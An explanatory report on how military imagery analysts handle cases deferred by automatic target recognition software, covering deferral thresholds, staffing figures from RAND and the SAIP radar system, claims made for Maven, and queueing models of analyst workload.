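# Analyst Workload, Attention and Alert Fatigue in Military Imagery and Video Review

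## How military imagery is reviewed and what machines hand to people

Imagery analysts study photographs, video and radar images from military aircraft, drones and satellites, and tell commanders what is in them. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software now does part of this work by marking or naming likely military targets. When its confidence is low, it can leave the decision to an analyst. This is called a deferral, and the share of all cases deferred is the deferral rate. Each deferred case takes analysts' time and attention, both of which are limited. Few published experiments involve serving analysts, so most of what researchers know about these limits comes from studies of other professionals, students and simulated reviewers.

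### One video feed, from the camera to the ground unit

The US military divides the work on collected imagery into processing, exploitation and dissemination. Processing turns the raw collection into a form people can use, exploitation is the analysis that produces intelligence from it, and dissemination delivers that intelligence to its users. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US Air Force, explained these terms in *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), by Menthe, Cordova, Rhodes and colleagues.

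The same study describes how a drone's video was handled during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A crew in the region launched a Predator or a Reaper, the Air Force's two main drones of the period, and a second crew, often at a base in Nevada, took control by satellite link. The second crew's pilot flew the aircraft while a sensor operator pointed the camera where the "customer", usually the commander of a ground unit, wanted it. The video went to the Distributed Common Ground System, a network of Air Force intelligence sites around the world, where an exploitation crew watched it with a delay of a few seconds. The exploitation crew reported what it noticed to the aircrew and the ground unit by text in online chat rooms.

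At least one analyst in the exploitation crew watched the video continuously. Another communicated with the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit, and a supervisor oversaw the crew. Watching and communicating were separate jobs because an analyst who must not look away from the video cannot read chat, and RAND found that analysts commonly took part in a dozen chat rooms at once. The aircrew and the ground unit also spoke by radio, which the exploitation crew normally could not hear, and the speakers did not always copy what they had said into the chat.

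The pace of drone video analysis varies a great deal. *Flexibility Versus Expertise* (Hollock, 2017), a study by an Air Force major who interviewed four imagery specialists, describes drones that circle over one area for an entire shift while nothing significant happens. On other days the same analysts follow a fast pursuit or support troops under fire. Because the drones carry weapons, the analysts must also warn the pilot before a strike if it puts civilians at risk or might break the law of armed conflict. Analysts of still images, on the same operations floor, work at a steadier pace. A more experienced colleague gives them images one at a time, and they research the area, look up earlier intelligence and build a report, usually with less urgency.

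Carriere reports in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components* that between 2019 and 2025 the Air Force moved from crews tied to one type of aircraft to "analysis and exploitation teams", which form around an intelligence problem and use any relevant sources, including satellites. RAND's description of a crew is therefore still useful for understanding how a feed is reviewed, though it no longer reflects how the Air Force staffs that work.

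### Video, wide-area video and radar

Full-motion video runs at about 24 frames a second or more, fast enough to look fluid. It usually shows a narrow view, which analysts compare to looking through a soda straw. According to RAND, such a camera covers tens or hundreds of square metres at equivalent resolution.

Wide-area video covers more ground at a lower frame rate. Gorgon Stare, the first Air Force sensor of this kind, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second. The full image was too large to show on one screen at full resolution, so the plan was to send analysts sections of it. They would see anything that happened outside those sections late or not at all.

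Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds detailed images from radar echoes and works by day, by night and through cloud. The images are hard to read because they can be noisy, coarse and geometrically distorted. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) holds that only well-trained, experienced readers can tell similar targets apart in them. Hollock likewise calls radar analysis a skill that few master easily. A system that defers radar cases to people therefore has fewer suitable analysts to draw on than the total number of analysts suggests.

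### What the software does with a detection

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 review of target recognition in radar imagery, divides the task into two stages. Detection finds the places in a large image where a target may be, and classification decides what is at each place. If detection misses a target, the classifier never receives it and cannot defer it to an analyst, whatever its settings.

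The software can accept a detection as a target, reject it as something else, or defer it, usually based on a confidence threshold. Suppose a system gives every detection a probability of being a tank and the threshold is 0.9. The system accepts detections that score 0.9 or more. It rejects those that score 0.1 or less, because it is then at least 90% confident that the object is not a tank, and defers everything in between.

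*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea of deferral to work by Chow in 1970, under the name "reject option". In that literature, "rejecting" a case means withholding the machine's answer, not dismissing the object. In an early military version, Laine's *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (2005) tuned target recognition on simulated and real radar data and included a maximum allowable rejection level, in effect a limit on the deferral rate. Performance depended in part on where that limit was set.

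In radar work, "rejection" can also mean leaving an object unlabelled because it is unlike anything in the model's training data. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, build models that do this, whereas an ordinary classifier would assign the object the nearest known label. Someone still has to decide whether to send a rejected object to an analyst or discard it.

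*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose decision model, also distinguishes deferral from abstention. A model abstains when it picks "I don't know" as its answer, which it learns to do in training. Deferral comes afterwards, when the user applies a threshold of their choice to the model's confidence. A unit could raise or lower its deferral rate from one shift to the next without retraining the model.

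### How the threshold fixes the deferral rate

The deferral rate is the share of cases with confidence below the threshold. Researchers more often report coverage, the share of cases that the system decides alone. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives the deferral rate as one minus coverage. Raising the threshold either increases the deferral rate or leaves it unchanged. Users raise it in the hope that the system will make fewer errors on the cases it keeps.

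The share of cases a system hands to people at a given confidence threshold depends on how its scores are distributed, and it can vary widely. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a small model imitated the choices of a "teacher" in 30,385 recorded situations from a video game. At a threshold of 0.9, it decided 90.8% of them alone and left 9.2% for a larger model or a person. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) used the same threshold for a system that inspects factory surfaces for defects, and 237 of 270 test images (87.8%) fell below it and went to human review.

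The two systems also passed very different kinds of case to people. The game model's answers matched its teacher's 98.4% of the time on the cases it kept and 96.1% of the time overall, which implies a match rate of only about 73% on the harder cases it passed on. The factory system made two errors in the test, both among the 237 images sent for review, so a reviewer would have had to check 235 correct answers to catch them. Neither test used military imagery, but they show that a staffing officer can't plan from a threshold of 0.9 until someone has run the system on the imagery it will be used on.

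The threshold can also give only coarse control over the deferral rate. Some AI models state their confidence as a round number, so many cases share one value, and *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests such models on brain scans, points out that a threshold cannot separate tied cases. The deferral rate then moves in jumps, and there may be no threshold that gives the rate that suits the available staff. The same paper warns against treating coverage as a measure of clinical workload, and the warning also applies to analysts' workload. A deferral rate of 10% means 100 cases when the system makes 1,000 detections and 10,000 when it makes 100,000. The hours these cases take depend on the review time, which is the average time an analyst needs to settle one case.

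The size of the unit that a machine defers to a person also matters. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* compares deferring single pixels with deferring whole images. Deferring pixels produces a patchwork that may be impractical for people to review, while deferring whole images discards the machine's good answers along with its doubtful ones. Designers of military systems face a similar choice between deferring a single vehicle, a frame or a clip, so two systems with the same deferral rate can create very different workloads for analysts.

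American intelligence already accepts some machine output without human review. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, runs a set of tools called NGA Maven. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, these tools detect and identify objects in imagery and video and direct analysts to unusual activity. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported that the agency was circulating some products that no human had helped make, under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The agency's director, Frank Whitworth, said that for targeting, warning and safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". A sister product for sharing military data, the Maven Smart System, has spread widely. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton,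 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

### Watching, checking and settling

People often use the term "human review" for several different tasks. An analyst may be watching a live feed for something rare, checking an alert the software has raised, or settling a case the software has deferred.

The eyes-on analyst's job is to watch the screen. Nothing prompts the analyst to pay more attention to one moment or one part of the screen than another. Hours may pass without an event, and if the analyst misses one, nobody may ever know.

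In checking, the analyst decides whether something the software has marked as a target really is one. Analysts at some ground stations checked each other's calls in a similar way before any software was involved. At a site in Kansas, RAND saw the feed shown a second time on a wall with a delay of 20 to 30 seconds, so that when one analyst called out an incident, another could look at it afresh. The danger is that an analyst who has seen many false alerts will dismiss a true one. RAND expected that target recognition software would eventually watch the feed for analysts and cue them to the segments that mattered, which would turn much of their watching into checking.

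In settling, the analyst decides cases that the software could not answer with enough confidence. These cases arrive in a queue, as images do for the still-imagery analyst, after the threshold has removed those that were easy for the software. The remaining cases may or may not be hard for a person too, as the factory system's 235 correct answers suggest.

One person may do all of these in a single shift, but findings about one task do not automatically apply to the others. Experiments in which people stare at a display for an hour or more are most relevant to watching, and studies of alarms are most relevant to checking. Both need care when applied to settling, because an analyst settling a case knows that it needs a decision and can often take the time to make it.

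### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists score all three jobs with the same few measures. When a target is present, the observer either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). When no target is present, the observer either reports one anyway (a false alarm) or reports nothing (a correct rejection). In the invented example below, three analysts review the same 1,000 clips, 100 with a target and 900 without.

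| Analyst | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Cautious | 60 | 40 | 28 | 872 | 2.12 | 0.81 |
| Tired | 60 | 40 | 90 | 810 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well an observer tells targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they say "target". The usual model assumes that the evidence an observer gets from a clip varies, following one bell curve for clips with targets and another of equal width for clips without. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is d′: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before saying "target". A common measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm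 rate)], which is zero for an observer who leans neither way and positive for one reluctant to report.

The cautious analyst and the tired analyst both miss 40 targets, so counting only misses would show no difference between them. The cautious analyst sees as well as the rested one but wants more proof, so new instructions might recover the lost targets, though with more false alarms. No instruction will do that for the tired analyst, who has become worse at telling the clips apart. The tired analyst's c is higher than the rested one's, even though both raise the same number of false alarms, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which shifts when the curves move closer together. Neither d′ nor c gives a system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, which also depends on how rare targets are.

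Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Whitworth as saying that Army leaders want to use Maven so that units can make 1,000 good decisions an hour in choosing and dismissing targets, or one every 3.6 seconds. Whether people can keep a real part in work at that speed depends on how many cases the available analysts can settle in the time they have, how well they judge those cases after hours on watch when few contain a target, and how seriously they still take each warning once most of the earlier ones have turned out to be false.

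## How many cases an analyst can review

A team's capacity is the greatest number of cases it can settle in an hour. It depends on how many analysts work on the queue, how much of each hour they give to it, and the review time:

capacity = analysts at the queue × share of each hour spent on it ÷ review time

Suppose four analysts each spend half of every hour on deferred cases, and each case takes three minutes, or a twentieth of an hour. The team can then review 4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 40 cases an hour. If the software makes 1,000 detections an hour, the team can keep up only if the software defers at most 4% of them. Cutting the review time to 90 seconds would double the team's capacity, and so would relieving the analysts of all their other work.

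The formula gives an upper limit, and cases start to queue before a team reaches it. It also counts wrong decisions the same as right ones. Analysts can usually go faster by looking less carefully, so a review time is of little use without the matching error rate.

### From posts to people

In 2012 the US Air Force's official standard for exploiting one drone's video was a crew of seven. RAND found that crews more often had three or four people, especially at the larger sites, which handled several feeds at once. Crew size varied with the site, the missions and the available staff.

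Filling one post day and night takes several people. The Air Force measured demand in combat air patrols, each of which used several aircraft in turn to watch a region or mission around the clock. RAND lists a maximum of 30 video analysts per patrol, which allows for shifts, leave and illness. Divided among seven posts, that is about 4.3 people per post.

RAND does not give this ratio of 4.3 people per post, and it may be too low. A week has 168 hours, so each person must spend 39 hours a week at the post, averaged over the year. On a 40-hour week, that leaves almost no time for holidays, sickness or training. Either analysts worked longer weeks or the real ratio was higher. Even so, a commander needs at least four or five analysts to keep one on a queue of deferred cases at all hours.

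Keeping one analyst watching the video at all times took four or five of those 30 people. The standard called for up to three imagery analysts per screen, but sites usually assigned two, and only one of them had to keep watching. The video analysts were a small part of the 192 people a patrol needed at full strength, who also included pilots, sensor operators, maintenance crews and 23 analysts of intercepted signals.

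An hour of live video takes an hour to watch, and one analyst covers one feed. A team can raise its capacity only by giving each analyst several screens, which leads to missed detections, or by deciding that some of the video doesn't need to be watched.

### The estimate of 117,000 analysts

That one-to-one rule implied a much larger workload when the Air Force began to buy wide-area cameras. RAND counted their output in "motion imagery spots", each the area that one narrow-view drone camera sees. Gorgon Stare would supply ten or more spots from one aircraft, and a planned successor called ARGUS could supply 65. The Air Force had fewer than 60 spots in all at the time and expected nearly 4,000 by 2015.

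RAND multiplied 3,900 views by the 30 analysts officially required for each drone feed and got 117,000 analysts. The Air Force then had about 4,750 people working on processing, exploitation and dissemination for all its drones, and about 332,000 active-duty members.

RAND called the result a fictitious "scare number". The calculation used the official crew of seven. Using actual crew sizes would roughly halve the result, but RAND considered that total untenable too. Supervisors could also cover more than one feed. At a site in Indiana, one commander oversaw four video missions.

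The weakest assumption was that a section of wide-area video needs the same crew as a drone feed because it covers the same amount of ground. The Air Force had not yet decided what staff such a section needed. RAND proposed basing staffing on the intelligence commanders wanted instead of the quantity of video. It judged that target recognition software was not yet ready to take over watching the video.

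Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in an interview that Techyes republished that before the project began in 2017, the military sometimes analysed as little as 4% of the drone video it collected. If that is right, watching all of it would have taken 25 times as many analyst hours. RAND wrote in 2012 that Air Force analysts had to observe everything collected, so the two accounts may cover different services or different kinds of video.

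### A radar system built around two minutes per image

The designers of Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP), an American radar system of the 1990s, worked out an analyst's time much more precisely. SAIP, whose name uses the abbreviation for imagery intelligence, was a project of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led work on its target recognition.

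*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports that seven image analysts and a supervisor typically needed about 30 minutes to produce a target report in a conflict. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could do it within five minutes of receiving the data, which would cut staff time from about 240 minutes to 15. Neither the 30-minute nor the five-minute figure comes from a timed trial. The 30-minute figure is also open to doubt, because *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) puts the delay in existing systems at five to fifteen minutes.

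According to Sisterson and colleagues, the five-minute limit came from studies of the hunt for mobile missile launchers, such as those that carry Scuds. The studies had concluded that a report must go out less than five minutes after the radar first images the target. The designers allotted two minutes to the computers and two to the analyst. The radar, planned for the Global Hawk drone, would produce an image for review about once a minute, so two analysts taking alternate images would have two minutes for each image.

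The speed of the aircraft and the number of analysts therefore set the time allowed for reviewing each image in this design. In the capacity formula, two analysts who work the whole hour at two minutes an image can review 60 images an hour, exactly the rate at which the images arrive. This is a utilisation of 1, which leaves no spare time for a difficult image or a break. However, the designers let images queue when analysts fell behind, and the software moved those with high-priority targets to the front. The system also had room for a third workstation.

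SAIP reduced the analysts' workload in stages. A detector marked every bright object in the radar image. A discrimination step then scored each object on how closely it resembled a target and discarded those with low scores. A classifier compared the remaining objects with stored images of known vehicles and either named the best match or labelled the object "unknown". The software also grouped detections into likely military units. The analysts decided what the targets actually were and wrote the report.

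Novak and colleagues tested a simplified version of these stages on 1,528 images of military vehicles and on radar images of about 30 square kilometres without targets. The detector raised 905 false alarms in the area without targets. The discrimination stage reduced these to 30, and the classification stage reduced them to three. The table applies those rates to a one-minute image, which would cover 138 square kilometres at the design's coverage rate of 2.3 square kilometres a second. The last column divides the analyst's two minutes among the false alarms, assuming there is nothing else to look at.

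| After this stage | False alarms per km² | Targets still detected | False alarms per image | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 30 | 95% | 4,140 | 0.03 seconds |
| Discrimination | 1 | 90% | 138 | 0.9 seconds |
| Classification | 0.1 | 80% | 14 | 9 seconds |

(Sisterson and colleagues give the size of an image as "around 10 km²", which cannot be right at one image a minute. A square ten kilometres on a side would come much closer.)

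Only the last row leaves time for a person to look at each mark, but the share of targets that the system loses doubles from 10% in the second row to 20% in the third. The analyst gets no cue for lost targets. The design did require an analyst to look at all the imagery, at least at low resolution, so the analyst still had some chance of noticing them.

The rate of 0.1 is also uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms from one part of Alabama. With so few, the true rate could be nearly three times as high. In a different set of radar images that Sisterson and colleagues describe, the detector averaged 170 false alarms per square kilometre, more than five times as many as in the Alabama images, and several hundred in some places. An analyst's workload would have varied just as much with the terrain below the aircraft.

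The designers sized the computers for an even worse case, with 25 real targets and 110 false alarms per square kilometre. After discrimination, 54 detections a second would remain, nearly all of them real. An analyst with two minutes for each one-minute image would have to review about 3,200 detections, or 27 a second. Nobody can review vehicles one by one at that speed, so an analyst could cope only by judging whole groups, such as a tank battalion, at once. The number of cases in a queue therefore depends on what the software counts as one case.

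Analysts would also have had to correct roughly three in ten of the classifier's labels within the same two minutes. In the tests by Novak and colleagues, the classifier labeled about 70% of the vehicle images correctly, if "unknown" counts as correct for a vehicle outside its library.

In March and April 1997, SAIP's developers used it to observe two military exercises with radar images from a U-2 aircraft. Over seven flights and 23.75 hours, it handled 1,529 batches of images, or 64 an hour, close to the planned rate. The rate ranged from 41 an hour on the slowest flight to 106 on the fastest. If a batch was about one image for review, two analysts each had 68 seconds per image on the fastest flight instead of two minutes.

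Sisterson and colleagues report that the system ran reliably and well within its capacity, which showed that the computers could keep up with the radar. They also report that the image analysts "seemed pleased", but not how long the analysts spent on each image, how many targets they found or how many false alarms they accepted. The trial therefore did not establish whether two analysts could keep up with the radar.

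### Timings from people who review video

The closest thing to a measured review time for serving analysts comes from an Army test of a video search tool called Advanced Video Activity Analytics. *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics* (Wilson and Patel, 2015) reports the results. The Army Research Laboratory ran the test in June 2014 at the Army's intelligence centre in Fort Huachuca, Arizona, with eight analysts, all experienced combat soldiers.

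Each analyst did four ten-minute searches of stored video, looking for a particular target in each and marking anything else of intelligence value. In two of the searches, they could use a filter that rated video quality and hid poor footage.

| Average per search | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the search returned | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Videos the analyst viewed | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Main target found | 57% | 80% |
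| Minutes to find it, when found | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Items marked | 5.6 | 6.5 |

If the analysts used the full ten minutes, they spent about 1.9 minutes on each video without the filter and 2.7 minutes with it, including the time for searching and marking. At those rates, an analyst could review 32 videos an hour without the filter and 22 with it. An analyst working at the faster rate would still have missed the main target in more than four out of ten searches.

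The filter more than halved the number of videos available, but it did not make the work quicker or lighter. The analysts seem to have used the time saved to look longer at the remaining videos. Average workload, measured from brain-wave recordings of six participants, was the same with and without the filter. Wilson and Patel think analysts found targets sooner without the filter mainly because they found fewer targets, and more obvious ones. A planner therefore cannot assume that analysts who are sent half as many cases will finish in half the time.

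These results are only suggestive. Wilson and Patel state that the sample was too small for standard statistical tests. The averages are consistent with analysts finding 8 targets in 14 searches without the filter and 12 in 15 with it, so a few lucky searches could explain the difference. One analyst clicked to play or move through the video 419 times in the 40 minutes and another 10,882 times, which suggests that an average review time may describe few individuals well.

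The searches were more like detective work on an archive than like working through a queue of deferred cases. An analyst reviewing a deferred case already has the object on the screen and has to decide what it is. That could take a few seconds, or much longer if the analyst has to look up earlier images of the place. No public study has timed serving analysts doing this.

An Air Force experiment bears on RAND's unanswered question about staffing for wide-area video. Tripp, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of the sensitivity of physiological, performance, and subjective measures*, tested 20 students and alumni of a school for intelligence analysts in Dayton, Ohio. Only two had taken a class on full-motion video, so the group falls somewhere between the public and a trained crew. Participants watched 60-second clips of either ordinary drone-style video or wide-area video and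 counted things such as the people who entered a building. Experienced analysts had sorted the tasks into easy and difficult ones.

Difficult tasks led to larger counting errors and a higher reported workload. The type of imagery made no significant difference to workload, so for these novices the commander's question mattered more than the camera. The type of imagery did affect accuracy. Participants counted better on ordinary video when the task was easy and better on wide-area video when it was difficult. The experiment does not show how long a review takes, because the researchers fixed every clip at one minute and participants answered afterwards.

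Figures for the share of each hour that analysts can spend on a queue are even harder to find. Paul, Fendley and Gibbs (2013), in *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics*, state that an analyst spends 80% of the time discovering items of interest in imagery, but they cite no measurement. If the figure is roughly right, software that took over all the discovering would still leave 20% of the work, so each analyst could handle at most five times as much. The gain would be smaller if analysts also had to clear the software's false alarms.

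These gaps exist partly because the Air Force has not collected the data. *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne...* (Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study finished in draft in 2017, found very little reliable data for judging what intelligence flights achieve. Units recorded effort inconsistently, and those that assessed their work at all tended to measure quantity, such as hours of surveillance, rather than the quality of what they produced. Hours of surveillance don't show how many cases an analyst settled or how many of the decisions were correct.

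### What officials claim for Maven

Claims about Maven go far beyond anything in these studies. The best known, that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 case study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The comparison is with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*.

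NGA director Whitworth repeated the claim in 2025, saying that the corps had matched and even exceeded the 2003 performance with 20 people, according to Breaking Defense. A later CSET report gives the same numbers and dates the demonstration to "several years ago". It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Repeating the claim adds no evidence, because all these accounts appear to be based on the same demonstration.

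A hundredfold saving in staff also does not mean that analysts review images a hundred times faster, because a targeting cell does much more than look at images. Army Times lists collecting and processing data, seeking and granting permission, and matching munitions to targets among the steps that people did by hand before Maven. Software that passes data between desks can remove hundreds of clerical jobs without changing how long an analyst spends on each image. None of the published accounts breaks the saving down by task.

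To meet the corps's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people could spend an average of 72 seconds on each decision, provided that all of them are on duty and do nothing else. If 20 is the whole staff of a cell that runs day and night, then at 4.3 people per post, fewer than five are on duty at once, and they would have about 17 seconds per decision. SAIP's designers allowed two minutes for one image, and the soldiers at Fort Huachuca spent about as long on one video.

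Figures from the 2026 war in Iran are well below that goal. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that this was ten times what was possible before. That is about 42 targets an hour. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, summarised an extract from Manson's book under a headline figure of 5,000 targets a day, up from 100, which would be 208 an hour.

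These counts can't be compared directly because they measure different things. A strike comes at the end of a long process, while a "decision" in the corps's goal can also mean dismissing a possible target. Planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets weeks before the war. Neither count includes how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent or how many cases they rejected, so nobody outside the military can calculate a review time from them.

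In publicly reported tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The software did worse in terrain unlike the deserts that dominated its training data. These results give some reason to keep people in the process, but they do not include review times or show how accurate analysts would be on the cases that are hardest for the software, which it would defer to them.

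A high rate of targets handled can hide mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the men inside died. A survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected this claim. A throughput count would include the vehicle as a target handled whether or not the survivor's account is true.

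Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate per strike, even where they can establish who died.

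## Why waiting grows as analysts near full load

Many cases can end up waiting even when a team has enough capacity for all of them, because cases arrive at uneven intervals. Suppose a system makes 600 detections an hour and defers the doubtful 24%, or 144 cases, to six analysts. The analysts do nothing else and take two minutes on average to settle a case, so each can settle 30 an hour and the team can settle 180. Utilisation, the arrival rate divided by the team's capacity, is then 144 ÷ 180, or 80%.

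Utilisation must stay below 1, which here means a deferral rate below 30%. Above that rate, cases arrive faster than the team can settle them, and the queue grows for as long as the rate lasts. At exactly 30%, the queue still tends to grow without limit, because some analysts occasionally run out of cases and the team has no spare capacity to make up for that idle time when several cases arrive together.

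### The waiting formula

Queueing theorists call the standard model of such a team M/M/k. Each M stands for "memoryless", and k is the number of analysts. The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that the analysts share one queue and take the oldest case first. The mean wait before an analyst opens a case is

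W = C ÷ (kμ − λ)

where λ is the arrival rate (144 cases an hour), μ is the rate at which one analyst settles cases (30 an hour), and kμ is the capacity of the whole team (180 an hour). C is the probability that a new case finds every analyst busy:

C = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)! + B), with B = (aᵏ/k!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here a = λ/μ is the average number of busy analysts (4.8), ρ = λ/(kμ) is the utilisation (0.8), and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. These values give C = 0.52, so the mean wait is 0.52 ÷ 36 hours, or about 0.9 minutes.

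| Deferral rate | Cases an hour | Utilisation | Cases that wait at all | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90 | 50% | 10% | 4 seconds | almost none |
| 24% | 144 | 80% | 52% | 0.9 minutes | 3% |
| 27% | 162 | 90% | 74% | 2.5 minutes | 17% |
| 28.5% | 171 | 95% | 87% | 5.8 minutes | 41% |
| 29.5% | 177 | 98% | 95% | 19 minutes | 74% |

Going from 15% to 24% adds less than a minute to the mean wait, while going from 28.5% to 29.5% adds 13 minutes. The second increase adds more because the team's spare capacity, kμ − λ, is 36 cases an hour at 24% but only three at 29.5%. Close to full load, halving the spare capacity roughly doubles the wait.

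The waits in the table are long-run averages. At the highest rates, a queue takes many hours to reach them, so waits during a shift that starts with an empty queue would be shorter than those in the bottom rows.

### What a surge leaves behind

If detections double to 1,200 an hour for half an hour while the deferral rate stays at 24%, 288 cases an hour arrive. The team can settle 180 an hour, so the queue grows by 108 an hour and reaches about 54 cases. When detections return to normal, the team has only its usual spare capacity of 36 cases an hour, so clearing the queue takes 90 minutes.

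A case arriving at the end of the surge waits about 18 minutes. The average wait over the whole two hours is about nine minutes, ten times the normal. Most of the delayed cases arrive after the surge ends.

Recovery takes much longer if the team was busier to begin with. At a deferral rate of 27%, the same half-hour surge leaves a backlog of 72 cases, which takes four hours to clear. At 28.5%, it leaves 81 cases, which take nine hours, longer than an eight-hour shift.

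Swings of this size are realistic. If every batch of images from the 1997 SAIP flights took the same amount of work, a team staffed to be 80% busy at the average rate would have received work at about 130% of its capacity on the fastest flight.

### Where military work departs from the formula

Military cases are unlikely to arrive independently. A radar that passes over a vehicle park produces dozens of detections at once, and camouflage or bad weather can lower the software's confidence in all of them. Review times may also vary more than they do in the model.

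*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives a standard correction for a queue with one reviewer, which multiplies the wait by (c_a² + c_s²)/2. Here c_a² is the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of their mean, and c_s² is the same ratio for review times. Both ratios equal 1 in the M/M/k model, so the factor is also 1. Engineers often apply the same factor to teams as an approximation.

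If 95% of cases take one minute and 5% take 21 minutes, the average is still two minutes, but c_s² rises to 4.75 and the mean wait at 24% deferred goes from 0.9 to 2.5 minutes. Raising the deferral rate to 27% would increase the wait by the same amount. If arrivals are also bursty, with c_a² at 4, the wait reaches 3.8 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring harder work as well, in which case both problems occur together. There seem to be no published records of how deferred cases arrive at a military team, so outsiders cannot tell which values are realistic.

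Some cases expire before anyone opens them. At a deferral rate of 28.5%, 41% of the cases in the example would wait in the queue for more than five minutes, the time SAIP's designers allowed for a whole report. If expired cases drop out, the queue can stay short even when utilisation is above 1, which hides the overload. When 200 cases arrive each hour and the team can settle 180, at least 20 an hour go unreviewed, however short the queue is. Taking the oldest case first makes an overload worse, because analysts keep opening cases that are about to expire.

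Letting urgent cases jump the queue shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for the rest. Suppose one case in five is urgent and the deferral rate is 28.5%. Urgent cases then wait 21 seconds on average and the others 7.1 minutes, while the overall average stays at 5.8 minutes. The benefit depends on the software labelling cases correctly, since an urgent case labelled as ordinary waits with the ordinary cases, for about seven minutes on average.

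Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, study that problem for online content moderation. Their rule for ranking cases accounts for how often the classifier mistakes each kind of case for another, while the obvious rule treats every predicted label as true. They prove that their rule comes close to the lowest possible penalty for delay when the system is near full load. It also did well in a simulation that used real online comments but no human reviewers.

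Waiting time also depends on how a team shares out its cases. Lee and colleagues describe platforms that assign each case at random to one reviewer, to spread the mental strain fairly. If the six analysts in the example worked that way, the mean wait at 24% deferred would be eight minutes instead of 0.9, because cases would queue for one analyst while another was idle. Specialisation can also lengthen waits. If only two analysts can read radar images and radar cases keep them 80% busy, those cases wait 3.6 minutes on average, whatever the other four are doing.

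### Analysts whose speed depends on their load

M/M/k also assumes that an analyst's average speed never changes. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, replace that assumption with an operator who has a state x between 0 and 1. It rises towards 1 during work and falls towards 0 during rest:

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

where b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 otherwise, and τ sets how long past work continues to have an effect. The time the operator needs for the next task depends on x, typically along a U-shaped curve. An operator who has been idle is slow to get going, and one who has worked without a break slows down. Savla and Frazzoli took the idea from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines.

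They prove that the best possible rule for keeping the queue from growing without limit is to release the next task only when x is at or below a certain threshold, and otherwise to make the operator rest, even if tasks are waiting. If performance falls steeply enough at high load, an operator under this rule can handle a higher arrival rate than one who never rests.

Suppose an analyst takes two minutes per case when busy up to 80% of the time, but gradually slows to three minutes when working non-stop. The analyst settles 24 cases an hour when busy 80% of the time and 20 after slowing down. If 22 cases arrive each hour, an analyst taking regular pauses keeps up until a surge leaves a backlog. Once arrivals return to normal, the backlog shrinks by two cases an hour if the analyst keeps taking pauses, but eventually grows if the analyst works non-stop to clear it.

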